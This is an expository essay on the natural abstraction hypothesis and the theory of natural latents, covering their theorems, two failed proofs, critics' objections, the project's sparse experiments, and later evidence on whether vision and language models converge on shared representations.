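Temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chaos makes the molecular details of distant chunks nearly independent given the temperature. Chunk size also matters. The bias of a loaded die comes much closer to being natural over two batches of 500 rolls than over 1,000 single rolls, because one roll reveals little about the bias and 500 reveal a lot. Two or three parts are enough for most purposes, since *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out that the theory needs no more than that to establish that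 two agents' latents match.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each of X₁ and X₂ determines another latent Λ′. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but calculating Λ′ from X₁ always gives the same result as calculating it from X₂. Two independent quantities always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Λ allows just one value of Λ′.

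The approximate version needs a little algebra. Splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into the portion that X₁ would remove and the portion that it would leave gives

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because extra knowledge cannot increase average uncertainty. The first term is at most the information that X₁ shares with X₂ and Λ′ together, which is I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(X₁;Λ′|Λ,X₂). Of these two, the second is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Therefore

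H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the mediator determines the redundant latent to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound using diagrams.

Their worked example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch gives it with certainty and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias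 is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. This has a 6% chance of happening, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch gives its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight in this example.

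The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for at most 1 of them. Rounding the bias to one or two decimal places would account for more, but Carol's two batches would then give different rounded values more often. A finer summary improves mediation but worsens redundancy, and there may be no summary that does well on both.

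### The translation guarantee

The theorem matters for alignment because it can be used to compare concepts in two different minds. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Bob's model is otherwise unrestricted. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers if and only if her latent is natural.

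If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so his determines hers. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a mediator that Bob's is guaranteed to determine, the guarantee must hold for every mediator Bob could use. He could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. He could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two differ only in how the agents label the values.

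This is the most precise form of Wentworth's hypothesis about shared concepts so far, but it assumes a lot. The error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must still make exactly the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Many pairs of variables also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise unrelated.

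A latent can be natural without being a concept that anyone would use. If a random pair of 1,000 switches flips every second, then after enough time an early snapshot of the switches reveals only whether the number currently on is odd or even. Each snapshot determines this parity, and nothing else connects the snapshots, so the parity is a natural latent between them. But a person who could not see one of the switches would know nothing about the parity, and even someone who could see them all would probably never think to check it.

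### Two results that failed

Wentworth had long hoped to prove that natural abstractions give rise to exponential families, a convenient class of probability distributions. In an exponential family, the probability of x has the form h(x)·exp(θ·f(x) − A(θ)), where f(x) is a short list of features, θ gives their weights and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Normal distributions have this form, as do the distributions physicists use for the energies of gas molecules. A program that searched for abstractions could store such a distribution as a few numbers instead of an enormous table.

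The hope came from the classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. When someone estimates a coin's bias, the number of heads summarises everything relevant, however many flips there are. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, only exponential families allow a summary that stays small as the data grow. Wentworth extended it from independent data to systems in which each part interacts directly with only a few others, and Chan, Lang and Jenner checked this extension and wrote a formal proof.

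To apply it to abstractions, Wentworth needed the redundant information in a system to be low-dimensional, and he needed the system to keep its sparse pattern of interactions once that information was known. In a 2022 update on his plans, he was hopeful about a proof. *Natural Abstractions* reports that by March 2023 he considered the proof of the theorem meant to show that the sparse pattern is kept incorrect, and thought there was an 80% chance that the whole claim was false. He withdrew the result himself, without an experiment or a published counterexample.

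The second failure involved two definitions of natural latents. A deterministic natural latent is the kind described above, which each part determines almost completely. A stochastic natural latent only has to satisfy mediation and the condition that once you know one part, the other tells you almost nothing more about Λ (I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε, and the same with X₁ and X₂ exchanged). A gear's position paired with the result of an unrelated coin toss is still a stochastic natural latent, but it is no longer deterministic because you can't infer the toss from any part of the gear.

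Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give a better translation guarantee, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. In August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) and closed the bounty.

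The proof relied on a result that Wentworth and Lorell had published the day before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Suppose Λ meets both redundancy conditions to within ε, and a new latent Λ′ is drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Since Λ′ depends only on X₂, it meets one condition perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that it would meet the other to within 9ε. Their proof shrank all the errors in proportion until they were tiny, then treated KL divergence as an ordinary squared distance. Three steps, each of length at most √ε, cover a distance of at most 3√ε, which gives 9ε when squared.

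Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were working through the argument when a computer search found a probability distribution for which the error was more than ten times ε. They had checked the proof and were confident of every step, so Gillen assumed the result was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for it. Exact symbolic arithmetic then confirmed the counterexample, which led them to the faulty step.

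KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and dividing both by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 0.01 under one distribution and 0.04 under another, dividing both by 1,000 makes the difference between them very small, but one is still four times the other. In a later counterexample, the error was an arbitrarily large multiple of ε, so the theorem would still have been false with a larger number in place of 9.

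Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical work and had also dismissed them as rounding errors. In the discussion under their post, they gave an over 80% chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The checks were computer calculations on small made-up distributions, so they tested the mathematics, not the hypothesis about the world. They exposed the mistake within about two months of publication, but the same evidence had been available before publication and helped only once someone took it seriously.

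On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a repaired version, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which credits Gillen and Harwood with finding the error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P,Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

KL divergence averages over P, so it gives little weight to an outcome that is rare under P but common under Q. Resampling can make such outcomes common, and an error that contributed little to the original condition then becomes large. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives weight to the mismatch if the outcome is common under either distribution. With this measure, resampling approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation.

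The proof for which Wentworth and Lorell had closed the bounty remained invalid after the repair. They later added a note to the August post saying that they had been unable to fix the invalid step and that a new proof had followed a year later, in August 2026. Gillen and Harwood had meanwhile searched for counterexamples to the bounty claim. In the cases they tried at first, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the error of the best stochastic one, which made the claim plausible while it lacked a proof.

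*Natural Latents* appeared in September 2025, before anyone had found the mistake. Its theorems do not use resampling, so they still hold. In a post introducing the paper, Wentworth and Lorell explained that an earlier version had used stochastic latents because they were more general, even though deterministic ones gave a cleaner story. They justified the switch to deterministic latents by citing their recent proof that stochastic latents imply deterministic ones. For most of the following year, however, they had no valid proof that the deterministic theory applied as widely as the stochastic one.

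### The gaps that Chan, Lang and Jenner found

*Natural Abstractions*, published in March 2023, disputed Wentworth's view that the core theory was "80% nailed down". It listed several gaps, and Wentworth conceded most of them. Natural latents have since closed one of these gaps and narrowed another.

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens infinitely far along a chain, but most useful concepts apply at modest distances. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but has no detectable effect in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and said he had kept his proofs informal partly because he did not yet know how to handle finite approximations. He later said the finite case was harder than he had expected. The bounds for natural latents close this gap because they apply to any finite number of parts, with explicit errors in bits. They also cover a finite version of the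 Telephone Theorem. If a system has kept one component of its state after a certain time and scrambled the rest, that component is an approximate natural latent between the start and the end.

The choice of variables remains a problem because it can determine whether information is redundant. Suppose two particles are either both near +5 or both near −5 on a line. Each particle's position reveals which case holds, so that fact is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The centre of mass is near +5 or −5, but the separation is near zero in both cases, so only the centre of mass reveals which case holds and the fact is no longer redundant.

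Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world. In his view, it makes no sense to combine the states of distant patches into a single variable, and how one describes the inside of each patch doesn't matter. Some physicists who define the branches of a quantum wavefunction through redundant records also use spatial locality to choose their variables. One of the critics was not convinced by Wentworth's reply, since the centre of mass of many particles seems a reasonable variable. Natural latents do not settle the dispute, because *Natural Latents* assumes that the two agents can agree on some way of separating X₁ from X₂, and describes this assumption as crucial.

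The theory also ignores how a mind encodes its information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one agent stores a fact and another stores the output of such a function applied to that fact, both hold the same information, but nobody could translate from the second agent to the first. Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had become the main focus of his work.

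The 2025 theorem still has this gap, because it guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's but not that anyone could compute one from the other. This is a serious limitation for alignment, where the aim is to find a human concept inside an AI system and use it. A reader who later reviewed *Natural Abstractions* called for more attention to learning theory, which studies what a learner can acquire from limited data and computation. Learning theory matters here because, as the switches show, what makes a latent natural has little to do with how easily a learner would discover it.

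The remaining gaps concern whether abstractions are discrete and low-dimensional. A gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, and people treat these as separate concepts. The 2023 theory did not rule out a mind that used only a weighted sum of the two, with other minds using slightly different weights. Natural latents narrow this gap because all natural latents over the same parts contain the same information, so a weighted sum that leaves something out cannot be natural. But the pair "speed plus temperature" and "speed minus temperature" contains the same information as the original pair, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

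Wentworth once wrote that it was "basically proven" that distant parts of most physical systems interact through small summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that no theorem addressed the size of the summary. Wentworth admitted that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics to assume that deterministic constraints would be few. The definition of a natural latent does not limit its size either. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of the same million-bit file, the entire file is an exact natural latent. Only observation can therefore establish whether summaries are small in our universe.

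Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that no theorem showed that minds of any kind would learn these abstractions, and Wentworth basically agreed. *Natural Latents* gives two reasons to expect that they would. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that cannot rely on any single input should favour information it can get from several. When a natural latent exists, it is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as an intuition, and they have not proved that a trained network or a brain ends up with natural latents.

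## The natural abstraction project's own experiments

In April 2021, Wentworth planned a kind of experiment for each of his three claims. For abstractability, he would simulate a realistic system in detail and measure whether the information that reaches distant parts fits into a short summary. For human-compatibility, he would run the same kind of simulation and see whether people recognise what the summaries describe. For convergence, he would train a system to predict or act in a simulated environment whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions inside it. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he committed at least six months to the work, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

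All three experiments needed a program that could compute the abstractions of a simulated system. Wentworth hoped to build one by starting with the easiest kind of system and extending the method to harder ones.

### A network of 50,000 variables

The easiest kind is a linear system, in which every quantity is a weighted sum of others plus random noise. On 15 April 2021 Wentworth published results from a simulated network of 50,000 such quantities with normally distributed noise. He placed the quantities on a plane and connected each one only to those near it, because physical objects mostly affect what is next to them. He was picturing a solid object whose molecules push on their neighbours while heat jostles them.

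He picked groups of roughly 110 neighbouring variables in different parts of the network and asked how many numbers it takes to summarise everything one group reveals about another. For variables of this kind, the covariances contain the answer. The covariance of two variables is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if neither reveals anything about the other. Wentworth put the covariances in a matrix C, with a row for each variable in the first group and a column for each variable in the second. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple patterns:

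C = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u lists weights on the first group's variables, and each v lists weights on the second group's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0 measure the strength of each pattern. If only three are above zero, three weighted sums of the first group's variables contain all of that group's information about the second group, however many variables there are.

Suppose each group has two variables, and a hidden signal s with a variance of 1 reaches all four. The first group's variables are s and 2s, and the second group's are 3s and s, each plus its own independent noise. The rows of C are then (3, 1) and (6, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the singular values are about 7.1 and 0, and a full summary needs only one number. If another independent signal with the same variance also reaches the second variable in each group, the rows become (3, 1) and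 (6, 3). The singular values are then about 7.4 and 0.4, so a full summary needs two numbers.

In Wentworth's network, the four largest singular values for the first pair of groups were about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. He trusted the arithmetic only down to about a hundred-millionth of the largest value, and three values are above that cutoff. For the first group and a third one, the values were about 750 billion, 59 billion, 251 million and 2,200, and again three are above the cutoff. His most generous counts were seven and eight, far fewer than 110.

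The summaries also agreed with each other. The two strongest patterns in the first group were almost the same whether he compared it with the second group or the third, with correlations of about 0.996. The hypothesis requires this agreement, because observers in different positions would have little basis for a shared concept if their summaries differed.

When Wentworth enlarged a group, the number of boundary variables grew but the number of summary variables stayed the same. This ruled out the trivial explanation that the summary was just the boundary variables, which always summarise a group because all its influence on the rest of the network passes through them. He noted that a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem probably explained the result, and he later spent a couple of months proving one. This is the project's clearest case of a measurement suggesting a theorem,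 although the use he hoped to make of the theorem depended on a further claim whose proof failed.

The experiment used a favourable toy system. Wentworth said that for months he had strongly expected it to work. He set the connection strengths between two uninteresting extremes, one in which noise erases everything and one in which a single pattern dominates the network. He argued that a system that abstracts well there should do so everywhere. On random networks without a spatial layout, where any two points are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and agreed only some of the time.

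A newsletter summary posted under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that the result supports abstractability but is little evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. Another reader thought the right measure was how much information each extra dimension adds, not the number of dimensions. A third gave an example from botany. About eight traits of plant species, such as height and seed size, can be compressed into two dimensions that hold roughly 80% of the variation, but it is not obvious why one should stop at two. Wentworth avoided this problem only because he set his cutoff by the computer's rounding error, and most real measurements have no sharp drop at which to set one.

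### Chaos and the end of the linear approach

Wentworth hoped to handle more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions. For example, someone could simulate a few solid objects, each made of many small elements, with slight uncertainty about where every element starts. As long as the uncertainty stays small, the final positions depend almost linearly on the initial ones. A few patterns should then describe this dependence, and each pattern should correspond to the elements of one object. People recognise objects, so the result would also be relevant to human-compatibility.

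In a chaotic system, however, small uncertainties grow, and Wentworth thought chaos was central to why the world has natural abstractions. Within six months he had concluded that linear approximation could not handle chaos.

Two simple systems show why. In the first, a point on an endless line doubles its distance from zero at every step. In the second, a point on a circular track one metre long doubles its distance from a starting mark, going round again whenever the distance passes one metre. Both systems double the gap between nearby points, so they look identical in any small region. But after ten steps, you can divide the position of the point on the line by 1,024 to find where it began. On the circle, every final position has 1,024 possible starting points, spaced evenly around the track, so you can't tell which part of the track the point started from.

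The difference appears only when the point comes back around, and a calculation confined to a small region never includes that return. Such a calculation can measure how quickly nearby paths separate, but it cannot show which information chaos destroys and which survives. Wentworth needed to know this to compute abstractions.

Brute force was no alternative, because it means averaging over every combination of values that the variables in between could take. If those variables are 100 on–off switches, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checks a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call the general problem #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Some networks are much easier, as the linear one was, but no known shortcut works for all of them. Even storing the answer can be impossible,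 since a table of the joint states of 50 small patches of wood in a chair, with ten possible states each, would have 10⁵⁰ entries.

In September 2021 Wentworth wrote that he had given up on a fast loop for the moment and gone back to "glacially slow theorizing". Chaos had been the obstacle, so he turned to statistical mechanics, where physicists already describe chaotic systems with a few conserved quantities. This led him to the Telephone Theorem. He had found its main idea early but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while lying on a couch and staring at a diagram, he saw how to use it.

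One reader objected that Wentworth had given up on simple systems too soon, since many useful systems are not chaotic and some, such as linear systems with feedback, fall between his first network and full chaos. Wentworth replied that the Telephone Theorem was more general than his earlier work on chaos and covered chaotic systems too. His reply defends the theorem well, but it doesn't explain why he ran no experiments on the intermediate cases in the meantime.

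### Experiments that were always close

In the same September 2021 report, Wentworth said he felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that takes in a simulation and returns its natural abstractions. When a reader asked what software and how much computing power he would use for the tests, he said he would answer when the time came, and that the code would take much less time than the theory. In December 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by mid-2022. A year later, *The Plan − 2022 Update* reported that this "basically didn't happen".

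Wentworth did run two smaller experiments in 2022. Both he and Jeffery Andrade tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. People who watch it soon pick out recurring shapes, such as the five-cell "glider" that moves across the grid, which makes it a good place to look for concepts that humans and an algorithm might share. The attempt basically failed. Wentworth also looked for abstractions, in a restricted "local" sense, inside a small image-generating network, which he later said was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. He thought this experiment worked quite well.

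Both experiments used toy systems, and Wentworth had published neither by the time of the update, so nobody else could tell what had gone wrong in the Game of Life or what "quite well" meant for the digits. He wrote that he had learned what he needed for now and that theory was again limiting his progress. He considered this normal, since an experiment takes a few days or a couple of weeks, much less than a round of theory. But he also noted that theory had gone faster than expected and practice slower. He called this a potential red flag for a theory losing touch with reality, though the gap was still too small to worry him much.

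His next step was to implement the algorithms implied by his result on exponential families, an experiment that had been on hold until the theory was ready. By March 2023 he no longer believed the proof, and the theory turned out to be wrong.

### The dispute over missing tests

In their review that month, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that there had been no major empirical test almost two years after the project was announced and more than three years after Wentworth began working on abstraction, even though the theory was originally meant to make such tests possible. They listed April, September and December 2021 as times when Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. They accepted that some experiments need theory first, but were unsure whether the project was much closer to a major test than at the start. They thought ordinary interpretability research,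 meanwhile, was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts.

Wentworth replied that he liked the experiments they proposed and had run similar checks on MNIST networks the previous summer. He ran experiments only "insofar as they give me bits about what the right answers are", not to produce an impressive proof for other people. He thought academic incentives push researchers towards results that are easy to defend, which slows their learning. He also said he already had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form that outsiders could assess. He was still working out details for which it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing.

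If a network seems to lack a certain abstraction, the hypothesis could be false, the definition of abstraction could be poor, or the experimenter could have searched the wrong part of the network. An experimenter who can't tell which of these is the cause learns little from a negative result. One reviewer agreed that researchers can waste time making the wrong question precise, but saw an opposite danger in thinking about important problems for years without producing a concrete result others can use.

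Wentworth's reply explains why he had run few experiments, but not why he hadn't published them. Publishing a failure in the Game of Life could have saved someone else the same attempt, and describing the digit experiment would have let others try it on a larger network. His standard also leaves only the experimenter to judge how much an experiment has taught him, which is a weak safeguard in a subject where people often fail to notice their own mistakes.

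### The image editor

At the end of 2023, when natural latents were in place and could better handle approximation, Wentworth and Lorell tried to build a product. They looked for natural latents among the internal activations of a standard image generator. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could change one and see a sensible change in the picture. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), written during this work, says that a successful image editor would probably become a simple product so that the market could provide feedback.

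They hoped to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap by trying the easiest and crudest option at each step. Wentworth did not really expect this to succeed, since even a correct theory usually needs many rounds of adjustment before it works in practice, but he thought a failure would at least teach them something. After three or four months the editor did not work very well, and he and Lorell had learned little from it. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) he called the project "a pretty major mistake".

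This was the project's most ambitious experiment on a real trained system, but it could not have refuted the hypothesis, because Wentworth had assumed in advance that a correct theory might fail at the first attempt, and every shortcut added another possible explanation for a poor result. Testing one step at a time, perhaps beginning with whether the latents they found met the mediation and redundancy conditions, would have been slower but more likely to show where the problem was.

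A reader asked how to reconcile the failure with the success Wentworth reported in 2022. Wentworth answered that the two experiments had done about equally well and that the standard had risen. With the digits, moving anything in the image in any natural way was enough. With the editor, he and Lorell wanted changes such as moving one person's head. Expecting more of a later experiment is reasonable, but his answer means that "worked quite well" and "did not work very well" described similar performance. Readers could have seen this if he had published a measure of success in 2022.

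### Fluids and a second image project

Later in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. A computer cannot follow every small swirl in a large body of air or water, so engineers choose quantities that summarize the small scales and write rules for how those quantities affect the large scales. Wentworth hoped to use the theory to find the right summaries automatically. In the ideal case, the resulting simulator would make all existing ones obsolete. By the end of the year, the project had produced nothing notable.

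Fluids would make a more objective test than pictures, because anyone can measure the error of a fast simulation against a slow, detailed one, while whether an image edit feels natural is a matter of taste. Such a measurement could clearly refute the claim that natural latents give a smaller error for the same amount of computing. Wentworth and Lorell did not get far enough to test such a claim.

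By December 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator, but Wentworth said only that he might write more about it. He described the project's source of empirical feedback as "not really up and running yet", more than three and a half years after he had proposed the loop between experiment and theory. But he was pleased with the theory, which had gone far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

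Wentworth preferred image generators to language models because he cares about patterns in the physical world, and the path from a physical dog to an image of one is simpler than the path to the word "dog". A statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" is a fact about text, and it is hard to work out what it implies about actual humans and dogs. Several interpretability researchers disagreed in the comments. One thought images were a mess of pixels, whereas text is already close to the concepts people use. Another reported a view in the field that more techniques work on large language models than on small networks of other kinds, though a colleague doubted that larger models are easier to interpret. Wentworth answered that starting with text would skip the conversion from raw scene to concept, which is one of the main things he wants to understand.

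### Ordinary physical systems as a source of feedback

In most of the project's checks, Wentworth and Lorell talk through how the mathematics would apply to systems they already understand, without using a trained network. *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives the example of a simulated rigid object, which can be represented as a set of connected particles that move together or as a grid of fixed cells that light up wherever the object is. They also consider versions in which the particles or the grid change over time.

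Describing the same object in a different form can expose weaknesses in a definition, and this doesn't require running a simulation. In a description based on particles, a few particles are enough to work out where the whole object is. In one based on fixed cells, an empty cell shows only that the object is somewhere else, and a cell the object occupies now may be empty a moment later. A definition based on information shared by a fixed set of parts may therefore identify the object in the first description but not in the second.

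If an idea survives the discussion, they write a small program to test it. Besides the Game of Life, they have used the Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours) and equations for chemicals that react as they spread. The programming usually takes days, and they spend most of their time on theory and discussion.

The programs are trials on toy systems. The discussions are the weakest grade of check, because both researchers already know what the right answer looks like. They can learn from them that a definition fails to capture a rigid object, but not that the world contains fewer natural abstractions than they think.

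Familiar systems are also a biased sample. Wentworth's 2021 post gives the example of a sled on a slope. Countless things could affect its speed, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. In slides for a talk on the hypothesis, Wentworth argued that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. But textbooks are full of systems that scientists managed to summarise. A reader of the 2021 post named the social sciences as an exception, and a comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives one from chemistry. Methanol freezes at about −98 °C, and no simple diagram explains why the figure is not −96 °C. A detailed simulation of the molecules gives the answer, but chemists do not try to draw it because the diagram would have too many arrows for anyone to follow. On this view, simple diagrams are common partly because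 people cannot follow complicated ones.

Another commenter compared Wentworth and Lorell to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. He thought natural latents lumped together things that seem importantly different, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". He wanted a slower study of many individual concepts before any general theory.

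Wentworth once tested an idea on a system he had not designed. Some years before 2023, he took equations that other scientists had fitted to data on how the bacterium *E. coli* steers towards food, and looked in them for a simple probabilistic model in which a single latent variable mediates between several clues. If the bacterium's chemistry contained such a model, one could say in a precise sense that the bacterium had beliefs about its surroundings.

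The calculation was so unstable that tiny changes in the numbers led to completely different answers. A pair of simple equations can behave the same way. If x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001, then x and y are both 1. Changing the last number to 2.002 makes x equal to 0 and y equal to 2. Wentworth concluded that his definition left too much open and omitted some of the conditions people rely on when they see something as an agent. One possible missing condition was that the variables in an agent's model must correspond to things in its environment. This strengthened his belief that a theory of agents needs a theory of abstraction. The experiment used a simplified system, but he learned something from it that he had not built in, and it took much less work than the image editor.

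### Two lines of work at the end of 2025

By December 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had moved their main effort from natural latents to searching for the next major idea. *The Plan − 2025 Update* divides the subject into a "territory-first" line and a "mind-first" line.

Territory-first research looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries the best ones for any observer. The gas in a box is the model case, since even a superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would soon have only the three conserved quantities to base predictions on. Natural latents came out of this research. The theory can identify which quantities should appear in a high-level description, but not how they affect one another. In a circuit, for instance, it might pick out voltage and current but not the law that connects them. It also offers little guidance on which representation of a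 summary is natural, or how to generate realistic small-scale detail from the summary. Wentworth still relies on checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems for feedback.

In the mind-first line, a researcher would start by training a network on images or video of real physical systems and working out how it represents them, then repeat this with other designs and data to see where the results agree. The third experiment of 2021 was planned similarly, except that the experimenter already knew the abstractions in a simulated environment and checked whether the network had learned them. Mind-first researchers hope to discover general laws for how patterns in the data become structures in a network, then use these laws to read unknown abstractions out of networks trained on the real world, so that the network would do the job of the abstraction thermometer.

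Wentworth described this second line as much less developed. He expects it to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings. A commenter replied that the basic version of that theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting. Real training moves in small steps, so it may never reach a good solution whose parts are useless until they are all in place. If so, two networks could learn different abstractions from the same world because their training took different routes. Comparing networks of several designs is a way to test this.

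## Whether different systems learn the same concepts: evidence from other researchers

Machine learning researchers have compared the insides of trained networks for years, mostly without natural latents in mind. Their experiments bear on the universality hypothesis, the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Several groups re-examined that evidence in 2026 and found real but coarse agreement between vision and language models.

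### Neighbours among pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and large enough networks infer the same world from either.

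To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption they found the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two sets:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k,

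where Vᵢ and Lᵢ are the neighbours of item i in the two models, k is 10 and n is 1,024. Two unrelated models would share a neighbour now and then by luck, for a score of about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with the vision models. If the hypothesis were false, the scores should have stayed near 0.01, or at least not risen with ability. But the highest score was about 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another, and those that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

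They offered three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. For an idealised world they also had a proof. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Its measure of the similarity between a and b then approaches, up to a constant,

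log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. Both networks therefore arrive at the same similarities.

Real captions do not meet that condition. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a description of a total solar eclipse may leave out what it is like to see one. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a convergence result for a family of training methods in actual use, in which a network learns to predict its representation of one observation from its representation of a related one. If two kinds of data render the same world, and the training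 pairs connect the same states of that world, networks trained separately learn the same representation up to a rotation. This is close to the kind of convergence theorem that Wentworth wanted. Researchers still need to find out how nearly photographs and captions satisfy its conditions.

### How much of the similarity survives closer measurement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger networks can appear more similar to each other than smaller ones do, even when they aren't. First, many similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations when the networks have many units and the experimenter has few test items. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck.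 Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600.

To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and repeated the calculation many times to see how high the score gets by chance. A raw score of 0.5 means little if shuffled captions often score 0.4. On a corrected scale, where 0 corresponds to that chance threshold of 0.4 and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

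Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks come to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

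The nearest-neighbour score has its own weakness, because 1,024 pictures is a sparse sample of the world. If a collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both place them closest to each other. With a thousand cars, the two models might pair them quite differently, one by pose and the other by make.

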